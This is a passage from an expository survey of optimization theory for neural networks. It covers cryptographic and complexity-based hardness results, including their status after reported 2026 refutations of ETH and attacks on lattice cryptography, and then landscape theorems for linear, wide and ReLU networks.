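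The known barriers to improper learning come from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string of bits that no fast method can tell apart from truly random bits. It is local if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), Daniely and Vardi assume that local generators can stretch the seed by any chosen polynomial factor. They conclude that no fast method can learn all ReLU networks with one hidden layer, even if the number of hidden neurons grows arbitrarily slowly with the number of inputs.

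The proof turns each of the generator's output bits into a training example. The input lists the positions of the seed bits that determine the output bit, and the label is that output bit. A small network with the seed built into its weights labels all the examples correctly. A method that could learn every such network would therefore be able to train on some of the output bits and predict the others better than chance. No method can do that with truly random bits, so this one would distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

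This kind of hardness is more difficult to dismiss than worst-case hardness because a randomly chosen seed gives a hard problem. But ordinary data are nothing like the output of a pseudorandom generator. The assumption that pseudorandom generators exist is also stronger than P ≠ NP. It implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

### Whether the attack on lattices matters here

Anthropic announced new attacks on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. Many cryptosystems designed to withstand quantum computers rely on lattice problems such as learning with errors (LWE). LWE is the task of recovering a hidden list of numbers from linear equations with small random errors. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are versions whose equations follow an algebraic pattern, which makes the cryptosystems more efficient.

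The attack exploits that pattern. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, the attack solves certain structured problems on a quantum computer in n^{O(log n)} steps, only slightly more than polynomial, where n measures the size of the structured parts. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The systems in use are safe for now. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gives an advantage only for structures much larger than those the standards use.

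None of this affects Daniely and Vardi's theorem, which assumes local generators rather than lattices. Other work on improper learning does use lattices. Klivans and Sherstov proved in the 2000s that learning an AND of many threshold units, which is Blum and Rivest's network with more hidden neurons, would break cryptosystems that rely on unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on these cryptosystems, and CIRG judges that other findings in the same set of papers strengthen the case for their security. But a hardness result that assumed Ring-LWE or Module-LWE is safe from quantum computers would lose its support.

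### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant δ > 0, every method needs at least 2^{δn} steps on some 3-SAT formulas with n variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The method also counts all the formula's solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. The proof checker Lean has verified a formal version of each result.

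Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's proof. Ryan Williams of MIT led the review and recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed ETH in 1999. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable and that the team produced a clearer one before publication.

Theorems that assume ETH are still correct as conditional statements, but because ETH is false, they give no reason to believe their conclusions. Froese and colleagues used ETH to show that brute-force training is essentially optimal, with an exponent that has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. That may still be true, but it needs another argument. Brand and colleagues called their algorithm essentially optimal for a single neuron because it matched this bound, so that claim is now unsupported too. Goel and colleagues proved some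 of their lower bounds for training to within a small additive error under Gap-ETH, the stronger assumption that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment violates a fixed share of the clauses. Since Gap-ETH implies ETH, it is also false.

Neither NP-hardness nor W[1]-hardness depends on ETH. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation of ETH removes one argument for that assumption but does not contradict it. The exponent in the training time should therefore still grow with the number of inputs, d, though perhaps only like the square root of d.

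The new algorithms don't refute the assumption about local generators either, for a similar reason. Finding the seed from the output is a satisfiability problem, which the algorithms solve in 2^{o(n)} steps for a seed of n bits, but Daniely and Vardi only need it to take more than polynomial time.

Training has not become any faster in practice either, since OpenAI's algorithm beats exhaustive search only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider's calculated threshold of 2^131071 applies to the faster version in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text improves on exhaustive search only when the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables.

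| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method finds the best weights on every dataset, even with two inputs (Froese and Hertrich) | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| No polynomial-time method always finds the fewest neurons that approximate a target (Lee) | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| The exponent of the running time must grow with the number of inputs (Froese and colleagues) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open, but no longer follows from ETH |
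| Brute-force training is essentially optimal (Froese and colleagues) | ETH | Assumption refuted |
| Some lower bounds for training to within a small additive error (Goel and colleagues) | Gap-ETH | Assumption refuted |
| An exact fit may have no quickly checkable proof (Bertschinger and colleagues) | NP ≠ ∃ℝ | Open, widely believed |
| Training deep networks with polynomial activations is outside NP (Doron-Arad and Mossel) | The polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes above NP, does not collapse | Open, widely believed |
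| No fast method learns all small ReLU networks, whatever model it outputs (Daniely and Vardi) | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Open, untouched by the lattice attack |
| No fast method learns every AND of many threshold units, whatever model it outputs (Klivans and Sherstov) | Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Open, no better attack found |

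## Why is every local minimum global in a linear network?

Hardness proofs show that some training problems are difficult, but they don't describe the loss surface of any particular network. Landscape theory starts from that surface, and its cleanest theorem is about networks with no activation function. Such a deep linear network multiplies its input x by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} … W_1 x.

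A linear network of any depth computes a linear map, the product A = W_L … W_1. The squared error is convex in A but not in the layers jointly. For example, the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² is convex in the product ab but not in a and b together. Regression can find the best A without gradient descent, but theorists use these networks to isolate the effect of depth, since any bad local minimum would have to come from multiplying the layers.

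### One hidden layer

By the late 1980s, simulations had led several researchers to believe that local minima were not a serious problem for gradient descent, but no one had proved it. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved it for linear networks with one hidden layer and squared error.

Their network has n inputs, n outputs and p hidden units, with p at most n. The hidden layer limits the rank of A, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, to p. Put the training inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the desired outputs in the columns of Y. The proof assumes that XXᵀ is invertible, meaning that the inputs vary in every direction, and that the matrix

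Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ

has n distinct positive eigenvalues. Σ describes how the predictions of the best linear map of any rank vary. Its eigenvectors are directions in which those predictions vary independently, and each eigenvalue measures how much they vary in that direction.

At a critical point where A has rank p, the network reproduces these predictions along p of the eigenvectors and outputs zero along the others. Its total squared error is a constant minus the sum of the corresponding p eigenvalues. Choosing the p largest gives the global minimum, and every other choice gives a saddle. With ten outputs and three hidden units, there are 120 choices, 119 of which give saddles. Critical points where A has lower rank are also saddles.

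For example, take two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. The input (1, 0) should give (2, 0), and (0, 1) should give (0, 1). An exact fit needs rank 2, but one hidden unit allows only rank 1. The network can fit the first example and output zero on the second, with a total squared error of 1, which is the global minimum. It can also fit the second and output zero on the first, with an error of 4. To see that this is only a saddle, give the hidden unit input weights (s, 1) and output weights (s, 1). At s = 0 the network fits only the second example, and in general its error is

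(s² − 2)² + 2s² = 4 − 2s² + s⁴,

which falls as s moves away from zero.

### Any number of layers

Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features of this landscape carry over to several hidden layers. Twenty-seven years later, *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved this for squared error, showing that every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The theorem holds for any depth and any widths, provided that there are at least as many inputs as outputs, XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, and Σ has distinct eigenvalues.

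These assumptions exclude some common cases, although Kawaguchi calls them realistic. XXᵀ cannot have full rank if there are fewer examples than input features, and data with equally common classes can easily produce repeated eigenvalues. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) removed the condition on eigenvalues. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) removed every condition on the data and allowed other losses, but its result requires wide hidden layers.

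| Source | Hidden layers | Loss | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | One, no wider than the input and output | Squared error | XXᵀ invertible, Σ with distinct positive eigenvalues |
| Kawaguchi | Any number, any widths | Squared error | XXᵀ and XYᵀ of full rank, Σ with distinct eigenvalues, no more outputs than inputs |
| Lu and Kawaguchi | Any number, any widths | Squared error | X and Y of full row rank |
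| Laurent and von Brecht | Any number, all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output | Any convex, differentiable loss | No conditions |

### Why there is always a way down

The proof is simplest when the hidden layers are wide, so that A can be any matrix. Write the loss as f(A), with f convex, and suppose that some small change in A would lower it. We need to show that a small change in the layers would lower the loss too.

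If the layers below the last one keep all inputs distinct, this is easy, because changing W_L alone can produce any small change in A. It is harder when the lower layers send some inputs to zero, because the last layer cannot then affect the output on those inputs. But in that case we can change how the upper layers treat signals that never reach them without changing A. Laurent and von Brecht show that if the original weights were a local minimum, all sufficiently small changes of this kind lead to other local minima. The gradient must be zero at every one of them, which is possible only if f has zero slope at A. Since f is convex, A is then a global minimum.

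The three-weight loss ½(abc − 1)² shows the same argument in miniature. Its slopes are

bc(abc − 1), ac(abc − 1) and ab(abc − 1),

which are all zero at the origin. Keep a at zero and raise b and c to a small number t. The product is still zero, so the loss is still ½, but the slope with respect to a is now −t². Raising a therefore lowers the loss, so the origin is not a local minimum.

**Narrow layers.** If the narrowest layer has width r, A can have rank at most r. The problem is then no longer convex even in A, because the average of two matrices of rank r can have a higher rank. Lu and Kawaguchi divide the proof into two cases:

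- If A has rank r, every nearby matrix of rank at most r is a product of nearby layers. A local minimum over the weights is therefore also a local minimum over the matrices of rank at most r. For squared error, every such minimum is global. As in the example with one hidden unit, a matrix that picks a smaller eigenvalue over a larger one can improve by turning towards the larger.
- If A has lower rank at a local minimum, small changes to the layers can raise its rank to r without changing the loss. They lead to another local minimum, which is global by the first case.

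This argument depends on the squared error. Go back to the example with one hidden unit, and count an error three times whenever the desired output is zero. The loss is still convex in the outputs and differentiable, but along the same path it is now

(s² − 2)² + 6s² = 4 + 2s² + s⁴,

which rises. No other small change of the weights lowers it either, so fitting only the second example has become a spurious local minimum. The rank limit is to blame here, rather than the layers. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) proves that in a linear network with a smooth convex loss, a spurious local minimum can occur only where A has the greatest rank the widths allow. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) likewise reduces the question for deep linear networks to the case of two weight matrices.

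Even with wide layers, a linear network can have spurious local minima if the loss has corners. Laurent and von Brecht give an example that amounts to a network with one input, fixed at 1, one hidden unit and two outputs. The loss is the absolute value of the first output plus max(0, 1 − second output). When the input weight is 0 and the output weights are 1 and 0, the loss is 1, although other weights bring it to 0. This point is a local minimum because any small change to the weights leaves the second output weight close to 0, so moving the input weight away from 0 raises the first term by more than it can lower the second.

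### Flat saddles

The gradient of ½(abc − 1)² is zero when abc = 1 or when at least two of the weights are zero. The critical points are therefore the surface abc = 1, where the loss is 0, and the three coordinate axes, where it is ½. At a point (a, 0, 0) the Hessian has eigenvalues a, −a and 0, so every point on the axes is a strict saddle except the origin, where the Hessian is zero.

Near the origin the loss is about ½ − abc. Setting all three weights to 0.01 lowers it by one millionth, whereas the same step in the two-weight network lowers the loss by one ten-thousandth. This flatness can make training very slow, even though there are always nearby weights with lower loss.

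Kawaguchi proves that the pattern is general. With one hidden layer every saddle is strict, and with two or more some saddles are degenerate. A saddle can be degenerate only if the product of the layers between the first and the last has a rank below the maximum the hidden widths allow. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in a chain of single weights, all second derivatives vanish when more than two weights are zero. A chain of four weights is therefore degenerate at every point on each coordinate axis, since at least three weights are zero there.

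### From linear networks to ReLUs

The theorem proves that depth and non-convexity do not create bad minima by themselves. This helps identify the cause when bad minima do appear, but it is weak evidence about practical networks. Sun and colleagues call the linear results early evidence, "though not strong", for the hypothesis that real networks have no bad minima.

Kawaguchi also claims the same properties for ReLU networks, under two assumptions. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

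output = q Σ_p x_p z_p w_p,

where x_p is the input at the start of path p, w_p is the product of the weights along it, and q is a scaling constant. The switch z_p is 1 if every ReLU on the path is active and 0 otherwise. The assumptions are that every switch is random, with the same probability ρ of being on, and that the switches are independent of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over the switches then replaces each z_p with ρ. With q = 1/ρ the two cancel, and the average output is exactly that of a linear network with the same weights.

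A real ReLU network is nonlinear only because its inputs and weights determine which paths are on. The assumptions remove this dependence. For example, the loss ½(b·max(0, a) − 1)² has flat spurious minima wherever a is negative, because the only path is then off. If the path is instead on with probability ρ regardless of a, the loss becomes ½(ab − 1)² and the spurious minima disappear.

The claim also depends on averaging the outputs before squaring the errors. If we average the squared errors instead, with ρ = ½, the loss has an extra term ½(ab)² and no longer matches the linear network's loss.

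Kawaguchi took both assumptions from earlier work by Choromanska and colleagues, which used seven. He describes the independence assumption as unrealistic and concludes that the theory does not yet apply directly in practice. The claim about ReLUs is therefore best read as a second theorem about linear networks. Still, under the theorem's conditions, any bad minima in a nonlinear network come from its activation functions, and *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) reports that slight nonlinearities are enough to create them.

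### What weight decay changes

Practitioners usually add weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, and the theorems above leave it out. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study the loss

‖M − W_L … W_1‖² + (λ/L) Σ ‖W_i‖²,

where M is a target matrix, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They assume that the hidden layers are wide enough for the product to equal any M. For almost every M, all global minima then have the same product, and each layer has the same norm at all of them.

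The penalty also evens out the curvature across global minima. Without it, the global minima of ½(abc − 1)² include both (1, 1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 3, and (100, 0.1, 0.1), where it is about 200. Kamber and Parhi prove that with the penalty, for chains of single weights and all but two special values of the target, the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at every global minimum.

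These results describe only the global minima, and weight decay can create bad local ones. With three weights and a target of 1, the loss is

(abc − 1)² + (λ/3)(a² + b² + c²).

The first term is flat to second order at the origin and the penalty curves upwards, so the origin is a local minimum for every positive λ. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) prove the same for linear networks with one output and at least two hidden layers in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 1 at the origin but about 0.29 at a = b = c = 0.96. Gradient descent with small steps takes all three weights to zero if they start at the same value below about 0.1. By Kamber and Parhi's formula, the origin becomes the global minimum once λ exceeds about 1.19.

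Once a linear network is penalised, its depth affects whether it can have spurious local minima. According to *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025), a penalised linear network with one hidden layer has no spurious local minima, and all its saddles are strict. With more hidden layers, spurious minima can appear, but there are no degenerate saddles except at special values of the penalty. In the three-weight network, for example, weight decay turns the flat saddle at the origin into a local minimum, which is spurious when the penalty is small.

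Ziyin and colleagues argue that this can affect practical training, because common initialization methods set the starting weights close enough to zero that training falls into the bad minimum when inputs and targets are only weakly related. When they increased the weight decay on ResNet18, a nonlinear image classifier, its performance fell to that of a trivial model, as a deep linear network's does. With strong enough weight decay, the zero solution can be the global minimum, so this collapse alone doesn't show that training got stuck.

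## Does making a network wide enough remove the bad minima?

Theorems about linear networks can't rule out spurious minima in ReLU networks. Other theorems cover nonlinear activations if the network is wide enough. Often some hidden layer must have about as many neurons as there are training examples, because a layer of that size can fit any labels.

### Fitting any labels

Suppose we have n training examples with one input each, x₁ < x₂ < … < x_n, and one hidden layer of n ReLUs. Let the first neuron compute max(0, x − x₁ + 1), and let each later neuron j compute max(0, x − x_{j−1}). Neuron j is then active on example j and all later examples, but on no earlier one. We can therefore choose the output weights in order, using the jth weight to make the output right at x_j without changing the output at earlier examples.

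For example, suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the labels 5, 0 and 7. The neurons compute max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2), and the output weights are 5, −10 and 12. At x = 3 the output is 15 − 20 + 12 = 7. An output bias can replace the first neuron, and then n − 1 neurons are enough.

With several inputs, we can pick a direction w that gives each example a different value of w·x, then apply the same construction to w·x. Almost any direction works if the examples are distinct.

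Deciding whether a network with two ReLUs can fit the training data exactly is NP-hard. But a network with n ReLUs can always fit n training points exactly, and finding the weights takes only sorting and arithmetic. The construction works equally well for random labels.

### Critical points of wide networks

The hidden outputs form a matrix Z with a row for each of the n examples and a column for each neuron. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the output weights is (2/n)Zᵀe, where e is the vector of errors. If Z has rank n, this gradient is zero only when e = 0, so any critical point with such a Z has zero loss. A spurious minimum can occur only where Z has lower rank, for instance because neurons duplicate one another or are inactive on every example.

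*The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) extends this argument to deep networks with smooth, increasing activations such as the sigmoid. If one hidden layer has at least n − 1 neurons, its outputs and the bias together have rank n for all weights outside a set of measure zero (one with no volume). A critical point outside that set is a global minimum if the later weight matrices also have full rank, which requires that the later layers not widen towards the output.

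The main theorem also covers critical points inside the exceptional set, provided the Hessian for the weights after the wide layer is invertible. It cannot be invertible if the wide layer has n or more neurons. Together with the bias, such a layer gives at least n + 1 columns of n numbers each, one per training example, so some nontrivial combination of the columns is zero on every example. Changing the next layer's weights along that combination leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian is not invertible. The main theorem therefore applies only when the wide layer has exactly n − 1 neurons. For wider layers, only the result outside the exceptional set remains.

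A set of measure zero may sound negligible, but training can end in one. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, give an example that amounts to a network with one hidden neuron, the activation z² and the single training example x = 1, y = 1. With half the squared error, the loss is

½(ba² − 1)².

Here Z is the single number a², which has rank 1 unless a = 0. At a = 0 and b = −1 the loss is ½. Small changes to the weights keep ba² at or below zero and cannot lower the loss, so this point is a spurious local minimum. Gradient descent with small steps from a = 0.1 and b = −1 converges to a = 0 and b ≈ −0.9975. Although the spurious minima all lie on the line a = 0, which has no area, gradient descent reaches that line from a whole region of starting points.

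### Valleys and basins

A bad valley is a region of the weights from which every path to a global minimum must first go uphill. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that a deep network has no bad valleys if one hidden layer has at least n neurons and the layers after it get steadily narrower. The result holds for any convex loss and for activations such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. For ordinary ReLUs, the proof needs every hidden layer to have at least n neurons.

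With one hidden layer, we can build the downhill path by first raising the rank of Z to n at constant loss, then changing only the output weights. If Z has rank below n, some neuron's outputs are a linear combination of the other neurons' outputs. We can gradually shift its output weight onto those neurons without changing what the network computes. Once its output weight is zero, we can change its incoming weights freely until its outputs are no longer a combination of the others. Repeating this raises the rank to n. Some choice of output weights then fits the labels exactly. Because the loss is convex in the output weights, it never rises as we move them in a straight line to that choice.

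Such a path can exist even from a spurious local minimum. In the example with the activation z², the loss is constant along the line a = 0. From the spurious minimum at (a, b) = (0, −1), we can follow this line to b = 1 and then raise a until the loss is zero, so the point is not in a bad valley. Gradient descent still stops there because the gradient is zero, so "no bad valley" is a weaker guarantee for training than "every local minimum is global". Flat spurious minima can remain at any width, and Sun and colleagues point out that a 1995 theorem ruling them out for wide sigmoid networks is false.

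Strictly speaking, neither property implies the other, because a bad valley need not contain a minimum. Li and colleagues give the function min(1 + e^t, (1 − t)²). Its only local minimum is the global one at t = 1, where it equals 0. But to the left of about t = −0.3, the function slopes down to the left, approaching 1 as t goes to minus infinity. Gradient descent with small steps from t = −2 would move left forever.

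Nguyen proved the stronger property that, with 2n neurons in the first hidden layer, the weights with loss at or below any given level form one connected region. A path of constant loss therefore joins any two global minima. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the requirement to n + 1 neurons and showed that n can be too few.

In a linear network, one extra neuron can connect separate sets of global minima. With one hidden neuron, the global minima of the loss ½(ab − 1)² form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. With a second hidden neuron, the loss is ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)². Setting a₁ = b₁ = cos t and a₂ = b₂ = sin t gives zero loss for every t. As t goes from 0 to π, the first neuron's weights move from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), while the second neuron's weights start and end at zero.

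Li and colleagues study a weaker property that holds for more networks. A basin is a bounded set of weights with lower loss than all the weights just outside it. They prove that if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, every basin contains a global minimum, for any convex loss and any continuous activation. They prove this first for certain smooth activations, then extend it to the rest by approximation. For some activations, fewer neurons are not enough, since for any width below n they construct a network with one hidden layer and a basin that contains no global minimum.

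However, they show that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no basins at any width. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its output weight by c doesn't change the network's output, so weights with equal loss extend to infinity and no bounded set can contain them. These networks include the ones with two ReLUs whose training is NP-hard, so the absence of basins cannot by itself make training easy.

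### Why gradient descent can reach zero loss

The theorems about valleys show that a downhill path exists, but gradient descent may not follow it. Nguyen warns that gradient descent can still fail because of saddle points or a bad starting point. Guaranteeing that it succeeds requires analyzing how the weights change during training.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, do this for a network with m hidden ReLUs,

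f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r max(0, w_r·x).

Each output weight a_r is randomly 1 or −1 and stays fixed. The hidden weights w_r start as random normal numbers, and gradient descent trains them on the squared error. The inputs have length 1, and no two are parallel. Let u be the list of the network's n predictions and y the list of labels. With very small steps, the predictions change according to

du/dt = H(y − u),

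where H is an n × n matrix. Its entry H_ij is x_i·x_j times the share of neurons that are active on both examples.

H is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training data. Its entries measure how much correcting the error on one example changes the prediction on another. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number, the error shrinks exponentially to zero. According to *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), this lower bound means the gradient can be small only where the loss is small. Training therefore cannot stall at a spurious critical point.

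A large width keeps the smallest eigenvalue of H positive. At the start, H is close to its average over random weights, whose smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive because no two inputs are parallel. Each neuron contributes little to the output, so the network can fit the data while each w_r moves only a distance proportional to 1/√m. These small movements switch few neurons on or off for any example, so H hardly changes and the error keeps shrinking. As long as no neuron switches, the output is linear in the hidden weights and the squared error is convex in them.

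The proof requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, and the other factors can be large too. For two perpendicular inputs, λ₀ is ½ and 1/λ₀⁴ is 16. If the angle between them is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, λ₀ falls to about 0.018 and 1/λ₀⁴ rises to about nine million.

Later work extended the result to deeper networks. According to *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026), Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved in 2019 that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, converges for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. The required width grows polynomially with the number of examples and the depth.

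These theorems explain less about neural networks than they may seem to, because a network whose weights barely move behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this lazy training. Du and colleagues note that one could instead fix the hidden weights and train only the output weights. That problem is convex, and a wide enough network reaches zero loss on it too. Their theorem also holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, so it guarantees low training loss but not accuracy on new examples.

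### How much width is needed

Researchers have reduced the required width a great deal since 2018, usually by adding conditions on the data or the network:

- Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, consider networks with one hidden layer, squared error and smooth activations. As *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) summarises their result, it is enough for the square root of the number of weights to exceed n. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, this takes about 10,000 hidden neurons. ReLUs need somewhat more.
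- *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) covers training both layers at once, with a width that grows more slowly than n².
- *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) treats deep ReLU networks with widths that grow linearly with n.
- *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) gives a width of order 1/λ², where λ is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The number of examples does not appear in this formula, but it still matters, because adding examples can only lower λ.

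Much narrower networks suffice for some classification problems. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proves that the width need only grow like a power of log n if the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network separates the classes with a margin. Unlike the other theorems here, this one also guarantees few errors on new examples. The margin differs between true and random labels, so the theorem does not guarantee that a narrow network will fit random labels.

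*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) reduces the required width to about log n for n examples, without lazy training. The input vectors must be nearly perpendicular to one another, which random data satisfy with high probability if each vector has on the order of n² coordinates, or a million for 1,000 examples. Such vectors are linearly independent, so just two ReLUs could fit any labels, one for the positive labels and one for the negative. Gradient descent needs more neurons because every example must start with a neuron that is active on it and whose output weight has the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions for a given example a quarter of the time. If the input vectors are close enough to perpendicular, 47 neurons are enough for 1,000 examples with 99% probability.

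The theorem also requires each neuron's output weight to start at least as large as the length of its vector of hidden weights. The default settings of PyTorch, a widely used software library, are very unlikely to satisfy this condition. Dana and colleagues give an example in which the condition doesn't hold and training fails to fit the data.

Two papers from 2026 cover many more networks but guarantee less about the loss. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers transformers, the architecture behind most language models. From almost every starting point, gradient descent comes close to a critical point, and every critical point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum. This does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum, because the critical point that training approaches may lie in that set, as in the example with the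 activation z². Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, report that the required width exceeds the number of examples times the dimension of the data, and call this "highly unrealistic".

Mu and Klabjan prove that, for any width, data and starting point, the smallest gradient found so far tends to zero if the activations are smooth and the step size is small enough for the current weights and loss. But the gradient is also zero at saddles and spurious minima, and it can tend to zero while the weights grow without limit. The guaranteed rate is also slow for deep networks. After T steps on a network with L layers, the bound on the squared gradient is of order 1/T^{1/L}, so with ten layers, making the bound ten times smaller takes ten billion times as many steps.

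| Source | Width | Main conditions | Loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Order n⁶ | Random start, no parallel inputs, one hidden layer | Squared error | Zero training loss |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | About n² weights in total | Random start, smooth activation, one hidden layer | Squared error | Zero training loss |
| Ji and Telgarsky | A power of log n | Kernel separates the classes with a margin, one hidden layer | Logistic | Few errors on new examples |
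| Dana and colleagues | Order log n | Nearly perpendicular inputs, large initial output weights, one hidden layer | Squared error | Zero training loss |
| Wang | More than n times the data dimension in one block | Smooth activations, almost any start | Squared error | Approach to a critical point |
| Mu and Klabjan | Any | Smooth activations, small enough steps | Squared error, logistic and others | Gradient tends to zero |

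### Training as a convex problem

For some networks, one can avoid the non-convex loss surface. In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen showed that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and weight decay is equivalent to solving a convex problem. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) describes the method, which starts by listing activation patterns. A neuron's activation pattern is the set of training examples on which it is active. As in Arora and colleagues' algorithm, fixing the pattern makes the neuron's output on the training data linear in its weights.

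Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with one row per example. For each possible pattern i, let D_i be the diagonal matrix with 1 for each active example and 0 for the others. The convex problem has two weight vectors for each pattern, v_i for neurons with positive output weights and w_i for neurons with negative ones. It chooses them to minimise

ℓ(Σ D_i X(v_i − w_i), y) + β Σ (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖),

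where ℓ is a convex loss and β sets the strength of the weight decay. Linear inequalities ensure that v_i and w_i really produce pattern i. The penalty is a sum of lengths because the size of an output weight can move into the hidden weights. At the best split between the two layers, a penalty on their squares reduces to a penalty on the length of the combined vector.

The list needs each pattern only once for each sign, because two neurons with the same pattern and sign can be merged without raising the objective. The convex problem and the original one have the same lowest value if the network has enough hidden neurons (n + 1 are always enough). Solving the convex problem then gives a global minimum of the loss including the penalty, whatever the starting point.

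The problem is slow to solve because there are so many patterns. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) bounds their number by a quantity exponential in the rank of the data, which is the number of independent directions among the inputs. For 1,000 points in the plane, a neuron has about a million possible patterns, so the problem has about two million weight vectors. Exhaustive search over ten neurons would take far longer than solving this problem, but when each point has ten coordinates, even the list of patterns is too long to write out.

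This is compatible with the NP-hardness of training. When the rank grows with the dataset, the convex problem becomes too large to write down in polynomial time. When the rank is fixed, the method takes polynomial time. Froese and Hertrich proved that training is NP-hard even with two-dimensional inputs, but their theorem fixes the number of neurons in advance, whereas the convex method may need up to n + 1 neurons.

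Recent papers extend the approach or try to reduce the computation it needs. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* shows that requiring most weights to be zero greatly reduces the number of patterns. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) replaces weight decay with a penalty on how quickly the output can change, and gives a convex problem for a restricted version of that task. Most applications use only a random sample of the patterns, as does *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, which cites a proof that the optimum stays the same under mild conditions. But if the sample misses patterns that every optimal network needs, the method returns a valid network that isn't a global minimum.

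## Where does the claim fail for ordinary nonlinear networks?

As a general statement, the claim that every local minimum of a neural network's training loss is globally optimal is false. One hidden ReLU and two training examples are enough to refute it. Let the network compute

f(x) = a·max(0, wx + b)

and train it on the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), with half the sum of the squared errors as the loss. The global minimum is 0, because a = w = 1 and b = 0 fit both points. At w = −1 and b = 0, the ReLU receives −1 on the first example and −2 on the second, so the network outputs zero on both and the loss is ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. As in the two-weight network with a ReLU, small changes to the weights leave the loss the same, so this is a flat spurious minimum for any value of a. Gradient descent cannot leave it because the gradient is zero.

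Practitioners call a ReLU dead if it outputs zero on every example. If w and b start as independent standard normal numbers, this one starts dead about 45% of the time. With ten hidden ReLUs, all ten start dead only about once in 3,000 tries, so wide networks rarely start in a spurious minimum caused by dead neurons. Leaky ReLUs, which have no flat part, avoid such minima altogether. But spurious minima also occur where every neuron is active.

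### Stuck at the best linear fit

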